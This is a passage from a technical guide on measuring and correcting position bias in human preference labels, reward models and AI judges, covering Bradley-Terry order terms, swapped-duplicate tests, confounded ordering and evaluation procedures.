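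The first slot's win share is a misleading measure of the order effect when stronger models come first more often. Suppose model A is better than model B by 0.5 in log-odds and comes first in 60% of their pairs, and raters ignore position. The first slot still wins 52.4% of the time, almost exactly what an order effect of 0.1 in log-odds would produce between equally good responses. A team should therefore check which models filled the first slot before interpreting the share.

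Small effects take many labels to detect. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of comparisons needed is about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²,

where p is the true share of first-slot wins.

| Order effect γ | First-slot share between equal responses | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51.0% | 19,600 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 3,100 |
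| 0.2 | 55.0% | 790 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 130 |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 17 |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that every pair is a tie and every label is independent. If one response in each pair is better by 1.5, position changes fewer verdicts, and detecting a γ of 0.1 takes about 8,800 comparisons. Labels from the same rater also tend to be correlated, because they reflect that rater's habits. If each rater supplies 100 labels and the correlation between those labels is only 0.01, the number of comparisons needed roughly doubles.

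When raters can declare ties, the estimate depends on how the team counts them. Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, give a shortcut for sports results. In their model, the first side wins if its advantage is above a threshold, loses if it is equally far below zero, and draws in between. They use the normal curve, but the equivalent for the Bradley-Terry model is

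γ ≈ ½ × [log-odds of a first-slot win − log-odds of a second-slot win],

where a tie counts as "not a win" for both slots. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the first response won 36.5% of pairs and the second won 41.6%, which gives −0.11. Dropping the ties gives −0.13, and counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives −0.10. All three figures treat the responses as equally good, and none can rule out that stronger models filled the second slot.

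### Swapped duplicates

Showing a pair again with the responses exchanged solves both problems. Suppose response A is better by Δ, and the same rater judges the pair in both orders. The probability that she picks the first response both times is σ(γ + Δ) × σ(γ − Δ). The probability that she picks the second both times is σ(−γ − Δ) × σ(−γ + Δ). Since σ(z) / σ(−z) = e^z, dividing one by the other gives

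e^(γ + Δ) × e^(γ − Δ) = e^(2γ).

The quality gap cancels out. If F is the number of pairs in which the rater picked the first response twice, and S the number in which she picked the second twice, then

γ = ½ log(F / S).

This holds for any mixture of easy and hard pairs, as long as γ is the same for all of them. A rater who recognises a pair and repeats her earlier verdict adds to neither F nor S. So if she is equally likely to do this whichever slot she picked the first time, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

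The split between F and S distinguishes a directed bias from ordinary inconsistency. In the table, one response in every pair is better by 1.5.

| What raters do | Same response twice | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Estimated γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore position | 70.2% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 0 |
| All lean towards the first slot by 0.5 | 67.6% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 0.50 |
| Half lean towards the first slot by 0.5, half towards the second | 67.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 0 |
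| One in ten always picks the first, the rest ignore position | 63.2% | 23.4% | 13.4% | 0.28 |

A single consistency figure, such as the 90% that Watts and colleagues report, would hardly distinguish the first three rows. The estimate of γ distinguishes the second row but not the third, where the raters' habits cancel out. Finding those habits requires a separate count for each rater. The last row looks like a mild lean except on easy pairs. When one response is better by 4, raters who lean by 0.5 pick the first slot in both orders for only 3% of pairs, compared with 12% for the group with one non-reader in ten.

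Estimating γ from a thousand swapped pairs like those in the first row would give a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to detect an effect the size of Copilot Arena's but not an effect of 0.1.

Repeats also assume that the first showing doesn't change the second answer in some other way. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) discusses this problem, called carryover, in survey experiments that measure the same person more than once. It recommends neither automatically pooling all the answers nor discarding the repeats. For surveys with a series of choices, it points to a test that compares an effect between earlier and later tasks. A labelling team can do the same by using the first-slot share to estimate γ from first showings alone, then checking whether γ changes in the repeats.

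### Identical pairs

If both responses are the same text, the reward gap is exactly zero and the first slot's share of wins is σ(γ), so estimating γ requires no model of quality. However, raters notice the repetition and may suspect a fault or a test, in which case their answers reveal little about how they treat real pairs. Identical pairs also measure only what people do when they have no reason to prefer either response. If undecided raters guess "first" but position has no influence on anyone else, identical pairs will show a large effect even though position barely affects the rest of the dataset.

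Pairs of identical responses are useless for training. Chi and colleagues report that Copilot Arena shows only one copy when two completions are identical. This is sensible for a product, but it means the logs contain no identical pairs. Two samples that differ by a word or a comma are a reasonable substitute, since a rater is less likely to find them strange.

### A correction from conjoint surveys

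Political scientists correct conjoint surveys by repeating a question with its options swapped. In these surveys, people choose between two invented profiles, such as candidates for office, whose features vary randomly. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) notes that asking each person to make several choices normally requires assuming that there is no carryover from one choice to the next and that profile order has no effect. Clayton and colleagues developed a correction for people who contradict themselves. At the end of the survey, respondents see one of their earlier choices again with the two profiles swapped, and the researchers record how often they pick the same profile.

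Suppose that each answer is the opposite of the respondent's real preference with probability τ. She agrees with herself if she makes no error or makes two, so

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ², which gives τ = ½ × [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)].

Errors pull every share towards 50%, and the correction reverses this:

corrected share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ).

With 80% agreement, τ is 11%, and an observed share of 60% becomes 63%.

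The method suits surveys that aim to describe what people would choose if they made no mistakes, but it can give badly wrong results with preference labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater's inconsistency is the evidence that two responses are close, so if she picks the better one 62% of the time, the other 38% of her choices are not errors. If every pair had that gap, agreement would be 53%, and the correction would turn 62% into 100%. A reward model trained on the result would learn to treat every slight preference as overwhelming.

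The correction also assumes that errors favor neither position. A rater who always picks the left-hand response will choose the other response whenever the order is swapped, so her agreement with herself is zero and the formula involves the square root of a negative number. Random errors can't push agreement below 50%, so a lower figure in a large sample means that position is determining many of the answers.

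### An order term in the Bradley-Terry model

When a dataset contains many models, a regression uses the labels more efficiently than separate counts. Davidson and Beaver added an order term to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977:

log-odds that the first response wins = r_first − r_second + γ.

Any logistic regression program can fit this, with γ as the intercept. Each row has +1 in the column for the model in the first slot, −1 in the column for the model in the second, and zero elsewhere. Because the regression estimates γ and the models' scores together, it can allow for a moderate imbalance in which model came first. In the earlier example, where A came first in 60% of pairs, the regression would correctly attribute the 52.4% to A's quality and estimate γ as zero.

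A constant added only to the score of the item in the first slot remains when one item's score is subtracted from the other's. Cattelan's warning that an intercept can't be identified in a related model concerns a different constant, one added to every item's score, which the subtraction cancels.

Papers and software also define the order effect differently. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes the term as α/2, so α is twice the γ used here. The *bpcs* package adds its γ to the second item, so a positive value means an advantage for the second. Its estimate of −0.001 for pairs of images is therefore an advantage for the first image, but one far too small to matter.

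#### Ties

In 1970 Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties, and David combined ties with an order effect in 1988. In Glickman's version, rewritten with γ, the three outcomes have probabilities proportional to

- first wins: exp(r_first + γ/2);
- second wins: exp(r_second − γ/2);
- tie: ν × exp((r_first + r_second) / 2).

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Dividing the first line by the second cancels ν and leaves exp(r_first − r_second + γ). If this model is right, a team that discards ties estimates the same γ as one that keeps them, but less precisely. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ν would be 0.56 and γ would be −0.13 if the two responses in every pair were equally good. The threshold model gave −0.11 from the same counts because it rests on a different assumption about which comparisons end in a tie. A team should therefore use the same tie rule for every dataset when it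 compares their order effects.

#### Order effects that vary

Raters can favor opposite positions, so a single γ may hide most of their order effects. One remedy is to give rater k an order effect of γ + u_k, where the u_k vary around zero with a standard deviation that the model estimates. The *bpcs* package lets raters differ in how much they like each item but not in how much position affects them, so fitting this model requires more general software.

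An estimate of one rater's order effect from fifty labels on near-ties has a standard error of about 0.28. If true effects vary between raters with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best estimate for a rater whose labels alone give 0.6 is only about 0.32, since much of the 0.6 is probably chance. Standard errors are also unreliable when raters differ in taste. As Cattelan's review explains, the basic model assumes that comparisons are independent, but comparisons by the same person rarely are.

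The order effect may also depend on the responses. Glickman studied this in chess, where White moves first. He analysed 24,888 games from the US Chess Opens of 2006 to 2019 with a model in which both White's advantage and the chance of a draw depend on the players' average strength. Between two players of average strength, γ was 0.18, and White won 54.5% of the games that had a winner. Between two strong players, it was 0.22, or 55.4%. The predicted chance of a draw, leaving White's advantage aside, rises from 24% to 28%. (Glickman gives 49% for strong players, but this doesn't follow from his formula.)

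The evidence that White's advantage grows with playing strength is weak, because the 95% interval for the growth runs from 0.000 (no growth) to 0.074. Glickman's full model fits much better than David's on a standard measure of fit, but the same measure ranks a model with no advantage for White above one with a constant advantage. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the clear advantage Glickman estimates, so the comparison of fits is somewhat suspect.

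For preference labels, letting γ vary with the length and topic of the responses is more promising than letting it vary with their strength. A team could fit separate values of γ for code and general prompts, or let γ change with the combined length of the two responses.

### What Copilot Arena's rates imply

In November 2024, Chi and colleagues published win rates by position for two of the models in Copilot Arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 86.7% of its votes when shown on top and 23.4% when shown below. Gemini Flash won 85% on top and 12.8% below.

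Let s be a model's advantage over its opponents, and γ the advantage of the top position. The model's log-odds of winning are s + γ when its response is on top and s − γ when it is below. Half the difference between these log-odds is γ, and half their sum is s.

| | Log-odds on top | Log-odds below | γ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.87 | −1.19 | 1.53 | 0.34 |
| Gemini Flash | 1.73 | −1.92 | 1.83 | −0.09 |

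In log-odds, the top position is worth about 1.5 for one model and 1.8 for the other, while the gap in strength between the models is only 0.44. If each model was on top half the time, Sonnet won 55.1% of its votes overall and Flash 48.9%, so an estimate that ignores position would put the gap at only 0.25.

These figures average over opponents. Mixing strong and weak opponents pulls the win rates towards 50%, so the true γ is probably somewhat larger. Also, Sonnet faced Flash but never itself, while Flash faced Sonnet, so Sonnet's opponents were a little weaker on average. With nine models paired evenly, this widens the gap by an eighth, and the head-to-head gap would be about 0.39. A regression on the individual votes would avoid both problems.

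The difference between 1.5 and 1.8 is probably not just chance. With 1,000 votes per model, the minimum in the data, the difference would be about 2.4 standard errors, though votes from the same programmer tend to be alike. It arises because Sonnet leads Flash by 10.6 percentage points when each is shown below but by only 1.7 when each is shown on top.

None of the simple explanations of the top position's advantage predicts this:

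- A constant push predicts the same gap in log-odds in both positions. The actual gaps are 0.73 below and 0.14 on top.
- If a fixed share of votes went to the top out of habit, the gap in percentage points would be the same in both positions. The rates would require 63% habitual votes for Sonnet and 72% for Flash.
- If programmers accepted the top completion whenever it was usable and looked at the other only when it wasn't, a better model would gain at least as much in odds on top as below. Sonnet's odds are 2.1 times Flash's below and only 1.15 times on top.

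Chi and colleagues (2025) report that users took a median of six seconds to choose the top completion, which by then was winning 86% of votes, and nine seconds to choose the bottom one. Users who chose the bottom completion took longer if the two were similar, as one would expect if they were comparing them, but similarity did not affect how long users took to choose the top one. Many votes for the top completion therefore seem to involve little comparison, and votes for the bottom one are better evidence about the code. Nobody has fitted a model that explains both the times and the win rates, and until someone does, a correction with a single γ will be only approximate for these data.

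### Adding the order term to the training loss

The same term fits into the loss for a reward model. For each label, let x be +1 if the chosen response came first and −1 if it came second. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + γx).

The team can fit γ along with the reward model or set it in advance. The finished model scores new responses using r alone. For direct preference optimisation, the γ term goes inside σ, alongside the difference that the method already computes.

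The term changes how much each label counts. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the reward model gives both responses the same score. Without the term, every label has a weight of 0.5. With it, a vote for the first response has a weight of 0.38 and a vote for the second has 0.62, because a rater who chose against the favoured position gave stronger evidence about the text. If the term models the bias correctly, the reward gaps return to their full size. The correction does not recover the information lost to position bias, so the labels still support less precise scores than unbiased ones would.

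A large reward model can memorise its training pairs. Its score differences then become too large, and γ can grow with them. It is safer to estimate γ from swapped duplicates or held-out pairs, then keep it fixed.

If the problem is raters who accept the first response without reading, a constant push is the wrong correction. For a share h of such votes, the probabilities should be

- first wins: h + (1 − h) × σ(r_first − r_second);
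- second wins: (1 − h) × σ(r_second − r_first).

The two corrections can agree closely on near-ties and disagree on easy pairs. The first of two equal responses wins 82% of the time under either a constant push with γ = 1.5 or the non-reading model with h = 0.64. If the second response is better by 3, it wins 82% of the time under the constant push but 34% under the non-reading model. A small set of pairs with an obvious winner, shown in both orders, will usually show which is more accurate.

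For most text comparisons, neither correction will change much if the order was random. The order term is more useful when one model's responses came first more often than the other's. If the new model is better by 0.2, the first slot adds 0.3, and the old model came first in 60% of pairs, training with the ordinary loss gives a gap of 0.14. Including the order term restores it to 0.20.

### Why fully confounded order cannot be corrected

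Suppose every pair contains one response from the old model and one from the new, and the old model's response always comes first. The log-odds that the old response wins are

r(old response) − r(new response) + γ.

Now pick any number c. Add c to the score of every old response and subtract c from γ. The log-odds become

[r(old response) + c] − r(new response) + (γ − c),

which equals the original expression. This is true for every pair, so both sets of scores predict exactly the same probability for every label. No quantity of labels can favour one set over the other. In one, the old model may be better and position may have no effect, while in the other, the old model may be worse and position may explain its wins.

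For example, if the old model wins 52.5% of the comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.1. The new model could be better by 0.2 with a first-slot advantage of 0.3, the two could be equal with an advantage of 0.1, or the old model could be better by 0.1 with no order effect.

The proof assumes that the reward model can distinguish old responses from new ones, which is usually possible from their style. The training software may still settle on a single value of γ if the model can't distinguish them perfectly, and it will settle on one even when the proof applies exactly. This happens because most training penalizes large values or otherwise favors small ones. A penalty on the scores shifts the difference between old and new responses into γ, and a penalty on γ shifts it into the scores, so the resulting value reflects the software's settings even though it looks like an estimate.

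A few reversed pairs are enough to separate the order effect from the difference between the models. With 10,000 labels split evenly between the two orders, the standard error of the gap between two closely matched models is about 0.02. If only 5% of the labels have the new model first, it is 0.05, and with 1% it is 0.10. A team that discovers the problem late can therefore keep its existing labels and collect several hundred more in the missing order. The new labels must come from the same screen and similar raters, since a change in either could look like an order effect.

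Another option is to take γ from a different dataset, much as search engines take click weights from a separate swapping experiment. Any error in the borrowed γ then carries over in full to the estimated gap between the models. This makes borrowing a poor choice for text, where published estimates disagree even about the sign of γ.

Familiarity has the same identification problem even when the order is random, because a bonus for the old model's style adds a constant to the scores of its responses wherever they appear.

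### Discarding pairs and allowing for flipped labels

A team with labels in both orders could avoid estimating γ by keeping only the pairs in which the same response won both times. Response A wins both times with probability σ(Δ + γ) × σ(Δ − γ), and B wins both times with probability σ(−Δ − γ) × σ(−Δ + γ). The ratio of these probabilities is e^(2Δ). Because γ cancels, the filter removes the order effect completely. The reward model then learns twice the true gap, which the team can correct by halving its scores.

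Each label that survives the filter requires two judgements, and the filter mainly discards near-ties. It discards 53% of exact ties when γ is 0.5 and 70% when γ is 1.5. Fitting an order term instead would make use of the evidence in those pairs that the two responses are close.

Other methods assume that some fraction ε of labels are simply wrong. A common version replaces the probability of the chosen response with

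(1 − ε) × σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + ε × σ(r_rejected − r_chosen).

This treats every label as equally likely to be flipped, but under an order effect the chance of a flip depends on which slot won and how obvious the answer was. The table shows what each method learns from unlimited labels when the first slot is worth 0.5. For the last method, ε is 3%, the rate that does the same damage as this order effect at near-ties.

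| Method | Random order, true gap 0.5 | Random order, true gap 3 | Old model always first, true gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.47 | 2.89 | 0.50 in favour of the old model |
| Loss with an order term | 0.50 | 3.00 | Cannot be determined |
| Only pairs with the same winner in both orders | 1.00 | 6.00 | Not possible, as no pair has both orders |
| Loss that assumes uniform flips | 0.50 | 3.70 | 0.53 in favour of the old model |

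Under random order, the uniform-flip loss corrects for flips on near-ties but overcorrects on easy pairs, where position seldom changes the label. Under confounded order, it makes the bias slightly worse, because it assumes that errors have pulled the old model's share towards 50% and so pushes the share further from 50%. With an ε of 10%, the false advantage would grow from 0.50 to 0.63.

### Do public leaderboards include an order term?

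The published formulas for several public comparison sites contain no order term, although one would be easy to fit. Copilot Arena's paper codes each vote by which model was on top, then fits the scores with "no intercept term". *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), which describes a leaderboard for models that answer questions about images, also codes votes by which model came first. It adds terms for style, such as length and bold text, but not for position.

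The same is true of *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which people compared language models trained by AI agents. The paper fits its ratings the same way as Arena.ai's leaderboard, with four style terms. The 795 votes behind its first set of ratings would have been enough to reliably detect an order effect only if it was about 0.2 or larger.

When order is random, omitting the order term γ mainly shrinks the gaps between scores, slightly on most sites and severely on Copilot Arena. Publishing γ would also be useful because these sites hold some of the largest collections of human comparisons, and their data could settle which position people favor when two texts appear on one screen.

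Adding an order term to a preference model does not correct errors in how it models quality. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Bradley-Terry gives each language model a single score, so the votes for A against C and B against C should predict the votes for A against B. This prediction fails for closely related language models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that had a winner, but their results against other models implied 60.3%.

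To measure the failure, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score gap between two models by a factor k that depended on how closely the models were related. For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. It was 1.12 for models from the same lab, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.37 for different versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). Related models also tied more often. One explanation is that near-copies share most of their features, so voters compare them on the few details that differ and disagree less about which is better.

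The size of the effect for versions depends on how the analysis treats ties, falling from 1.37 to 1.21 when every tie is included. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave similar estimates, but they were too imprecise to confirm each result separately.

A team choosing between an old and a new version of its model is in this situation, and leaderboard scores will tend to understate the winner's lead. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that the team could estimate the win rate to within about three percentage points from about 260 direct votes between the two versions. Votes against other models would leave an error of 2.5 points, however many the team collected. Collecting direct votes in balanced order therefore deals with both the misfit and the order effect.

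The misfit could also change the order effect itself, though nobody has tested this. If position adds a fixed amount to how good a response seems, and raters disagree less about everything else when the responses are near-copies, then γ should grow by the same factor k. An order effect of 0.13 between unrelated models would then be 0.18 between two versions of the same model.

It is less clear whether reward models have the same problem. A leaderboard averages over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores a response to one prompt. Some of the effect may come from related models being strong and weak on the same prompts, which a reward model can take into account. In an older dataset of human preferences between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a k of 1.17 for pairs written by the same model, but the effect was not clear in the training part of that dataset alone. If the effect is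 real, a reward model with a single scale for all pairs will underestimate the gaps between samples from one model, even after a perfect correction for order.

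## Testing reward models and AI judges in both orders

A pairwise reward model reads two responses together, so it can learn to favour whichever comes first. If a test always puts the preferred response first, this bias will inflate the model's measured accuracy. AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people, can have the same bias. Scoring every pair in both orders reveals the bias and can remove most of its effect on the verdicts.

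### How a pairwise model learns position

A pointwise model scores each response separately, so it can't favour a response for its position in a pair. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that it can still favour an answer for its place in a list of options inside the text. A pairwise model can learn the raters' order effect if the developer trains it on the responses in the positions the raters saw. Shuffling the responses after labelling prevents this, because their positions in the model's input are then unrelated to the positions the raters saw.

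The way developers store the data is a bigger risk. Preference datasets usually have a "chosen" column followed by a "rejected" column. If a training script reads the columns in that order, the right answer is always "first", and the model can reach near-zero loss without comparing the texts. A test script with the same mistake would then score the model at 100%, although the model would score only 50% if the order were random.

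### An evaluator that fell from 94.9% to 19.2%

A test that uses a fixed order can inflate results even when the training data is shuffled. Kirin (2026) corrected one such result in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, which examines whether a language model's internal states reveal which of two replies a person preferred. Kirin ran replies from the Anthropic dataset through a model called Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and trained a small evaluator to read its internal states. The evaluator computes a score from the difference between the states for the two replies, and a positive score means it picks the first reply.

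Training used 50,000 pairs in random order, but the test in version 1 of the paper always put the preferred reply first. The evaluator was right on 94.9% of the 8,552 pairs in that test. In version 3, from November 2026, Kirin swapped the replies, and accuracy fell to 19.2%. The evaluator picked the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of pairs. Averaging its scores over the two orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

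These figures imply that the evaluator picked the preferred reply in both orders for only about 19% of pairs, and the rejected reply in both orders for about 5%.

#### Separating content from order

Write s(c, r) for the score when the chosen reply comes first, and s(r, c) for the score when the rejected one does. Kirin splits the scores into two parts:

- content part = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]
- order part = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

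The content part is positive when the evaluator favours the chosen reply, whatever the order. The order part is positive when it favours the first slot. If the score is in log-odds, these are the model's own versions of Δ and γ. Here are three invented pairs:

| Pair | s(c, r) | s(r, c) | Content part | Order part | Test with chosen reply first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
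| 1 | 2.5 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | Right | Right |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 | Right | Wrong |

In pair 2, the evaluator picks whichever reply is first, but its score is higher when the chosen reply comes first, so the scores still contain some evidence about the text. In pair 3, the evaluator slightly favours the rejected reply, and the fixed-order test misses this. In the real evaluator, the order part averaged +1.26 and was typically 1.5 times as large as the content part.

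Version 1's order check could not detect a constant bias toward whichever reply came first. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the two sets of scores, which seemed good because a swap should reverse the score. But correlation measures only how scores vary around their averages. Adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, even if the amount is large enough to make the first reply win every time. The three pairs in the table have a correlation of −0.995, although the evaluator picks the first slot in five of six comparisons. The average order part, which should be near zero, would have revealed the bias.

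#### A peak that was not there

Version 1 also reported that accuracy peaked after the second pass through the training data and then collapsed, and credited a learning-rate schedule with stopping training at the right time. Version 3 tests all five saved copies of the evaluator:

| Passes through the training data | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy, scores averaged over both orders | Average order part |
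|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 61.4% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 57.1% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 61.1% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

Only the position bias rose and fell, so choosing a copy by the fixed-order test meant choosing the most biased one. Testing in random order avoids that mistake, but it understates what the second copy had learned about the text, because its position bias still overrides many correct judgements.

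Random training order should not give a model a lasting bias towards either slot, and the bias did disappear with more training, but Kirin does not establish why it appeared. A developer can prevent it by scoring each pair as ½[g(A, B) − g(B, A)], where g(A, B) is the raw output of a pairwise network. Swapping the replies then changes only the sign of the score. Kirin built a small network this way and compared it with one that scored each reply separately. The pairwise network was right on 65.6% of held-out pairs and the other on 64.9%, a difference of 0.7 points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4). Reading the replies together improved accuracy only a little here, though full-size reward models may benefit more.

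Two other mistakes affected simpler classifiers in the same project. One classifier's data had two rows per pair, one for each order, and version 1 split the rows at random between training and testing. The test set therefore contained reversed copies of training rows, and measured accuracy was 84.5% instead of 61.5%. Anyone who trains on both orders of each pair can make this mistake. In version 2, the software cut off the end of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This helped make 649 of 8,000 test pairs identical, and the test counted all of them as errors.

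### Position bias in larger reward models

Larger pairwise models fail the same test. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the reward model RRM-7B scored 75.8% on an instruction-following benchmark in the original order and 29.6% with every pair flipped. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise correct mathematical proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. Claude Opus 4.5 varied much less, scoring 85.0% and 69.7%.

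Training can reduce the bias. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model, which writes a critique before it scores two pieces of creative writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first training examples, and it scored the first piece higher about 60% of the time. The researchers kept only the 500 pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders and trained on each pair in both orders, but the resulting model favoured the second piece.

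Jia and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for scoring the human-preferred piece higher and balancing the two orders. The share of verdicts for the first piece moved to about 50% on average but kept swinging from batch to batch. They therefore gave a correct verdict less weight if it favoured the slot that was winning more often in that batch. If the first slot wins 60 of 100 comparisons, a correct verdict for it is weighted 40/50 = 0.8, and one for the second slot is weighted 60/50 = 1.2. This weighting made the swings visibly smaller.

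A 50% share can still result from opposite leanings that cancel out. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which is to reward the model for giving the same verdict in both orders. Balance also doesn't make a model accurate. The *Writing-Zero* model agreed with human preferences on 57.5% of the team's creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for a pointwise model trained on much more data.

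### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

AI judges, like human raters, show order effects, but for some judges these are very small. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges saw each pair in both orders and chose A, B or a tie on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. The table shows six of the judges and the average for all twelve.

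| Judge | First slot won in both orders | Second slot won in both orders | Verdict unchanged by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of twelve | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

Qwen3-32B has almost no overall lean toward either position, yet nearly a third of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped. Most of those changes were between a winner and a tie. Some may have been random, because each judge saw each order only once.

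These judges date from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias "has almost disappeared" from the five 2026 language models it tested as judges, but remains in all eight of the cheaper, specialised judges it calls typed decision models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that position bias varied widely among 21 judges. The share of wins going to the response shown first was 0.2 percentage points from an even split for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B.

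The direction of a judge's position bias can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot in *PRIMEAPE*, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, it picked the second slot in both orders for 273 pairs and the first in both for only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both for 1. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 judges and over 150,000 comparisons and found that the quality gap between responses strongly influenced position bias, while length had only a weak influence. A judge should therefore pass the both-orders test on the kind of pairs it will label, including near-ties.

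The wording of the question can also hide the direction of a judge's position bias. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that across three tasks, AI judges agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the human-preferred response came first and 69.3% when it came second. On harmlessness alone the pattern reversed, with averages of 68% and 59%. But the harmlessness prompt asked for the *more harmful* response, so the judges were again choosing the second response too often. The pooled figures therefore understate this bias.

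#### Comparison with people

Few human figures are comparable. In the closest, a swap test by Watts and colleagues, more than 90% of human verdicts stayed the same. The *PRIMEAPE* judges kept 71% of their verdicts in Hindi. This difference does not establish that people are more consistent, because the human verdicts were majority votes, often on easy pairs.

*PRIMEAPE* also has human labels, in which annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgements on every criterion except safety. If the responses were equally good, that would be an order effect of 0.3 to 0.6, larger than the imbalance in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. But annotators labelled each pair in only one order, so the better response may have been in slot A more often.

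The main advantage of AI judges is that they are cheap to test in both orders and have no memory of the first comparison when they make the second. Mikhailov and colleagues estimate that 396,900 judge calls cost at least $660, or about a sixth of a cent each. Their human annotators earned $25 an hour and spent an average of 12 minutes on a pair, which comes to about $5 per pair. Where even a second judge call is too expensive, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) offers a partial substitute, a classifier that uses a judge's internal states in one order to predict whether a swap would change its verdict.

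### What averaging over two orders fixes

Averaging the scores from both orders exactly cancels the part due to order, even if its size differs from pair to pair. This requires scores or probabilities. If a judge gives only verdicts, the usual rule is to call a pair a tie when the two verdicts conflict. For Kirin's evaluator, that would turn about 76% of pairs into ties. Counting each tie as half right would give 57% accuracy, the same as judging each pair once in a random order, whereas averaging the scores gave 64.7%.

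Averaging accuracy over the two orders does not correct the bias either. A study by He and colleagues averaged pairwise accuracy this way and found that AI judges agreed with people more often when scoring each response separately than when comparing two. The pairwise average still includes errors caused by position, so part of the gap might disappear if the researchers instead combined the judges' scores from both orders for each pair before measuring accuracy.

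Several other problems remain after averaging:

- **Length.** With both orders averaged, the *PRIMEAPE* judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people on the same pairs.
- **Self-preference.** In nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured the related model's responses by 5 to 11 points more than people and unrelated judges did.
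- **Shared mistakes.** The five best judges all gave the same verdict, and the human annotator disagreed, in 8.9% of comparisons. Adding more judges would not correct these cases.
- **Random variation.** Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran 29 close comparisons 50 times each on two OpenAI judges. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. The order varied between runs, so some of this may be position bias.
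- **Order within the instructions.** *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that rearranging the criteria in a scoring guide can change which response ranks first.
- **Bias in the human labels.** If position influenced the people who labelled the training or test data, scoring the model in both orders does not correct their labels.

### A test procedure

1. Put all copies of a pair, in either order, on the same side of the split between training and test data.
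2. Check the text that actually reaches the model. Count pairs that are identical after shortening, and give exact ties half credit.
3. Score every test pair in both orders, with the same prompt and settings.
4. Run a few hundred pairs again without swapping them, to measure how often verdicts change by chance.
5. Repeat the analysis for each main topic and for near-ties.

The report on the test should include

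- accuracy with the preferred response first, accuracy with it second, and accuracy after averaging the scores for each pair;
- the average order part, with its sign and a confidence interval;
- the share of pairs in which the first slot won both times and, separately, the share in which the second did;
- the share of verdicts that changed after a swap, beside the share that changed without one;
- the number of pairs, ties and unusable answers.

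The two slot shares need separate lines because common summaries combine them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses the difference in accuracy between the two orders, which equals the first share minus the second if ties are ignored. This difference is zero if each slot wins both times in 10% of pairs. *AesRM* (2026) uses the sum of the two shares, which would be 20% in that case, but also if the first slot won both times in 20% of pairs and the second slot in none.
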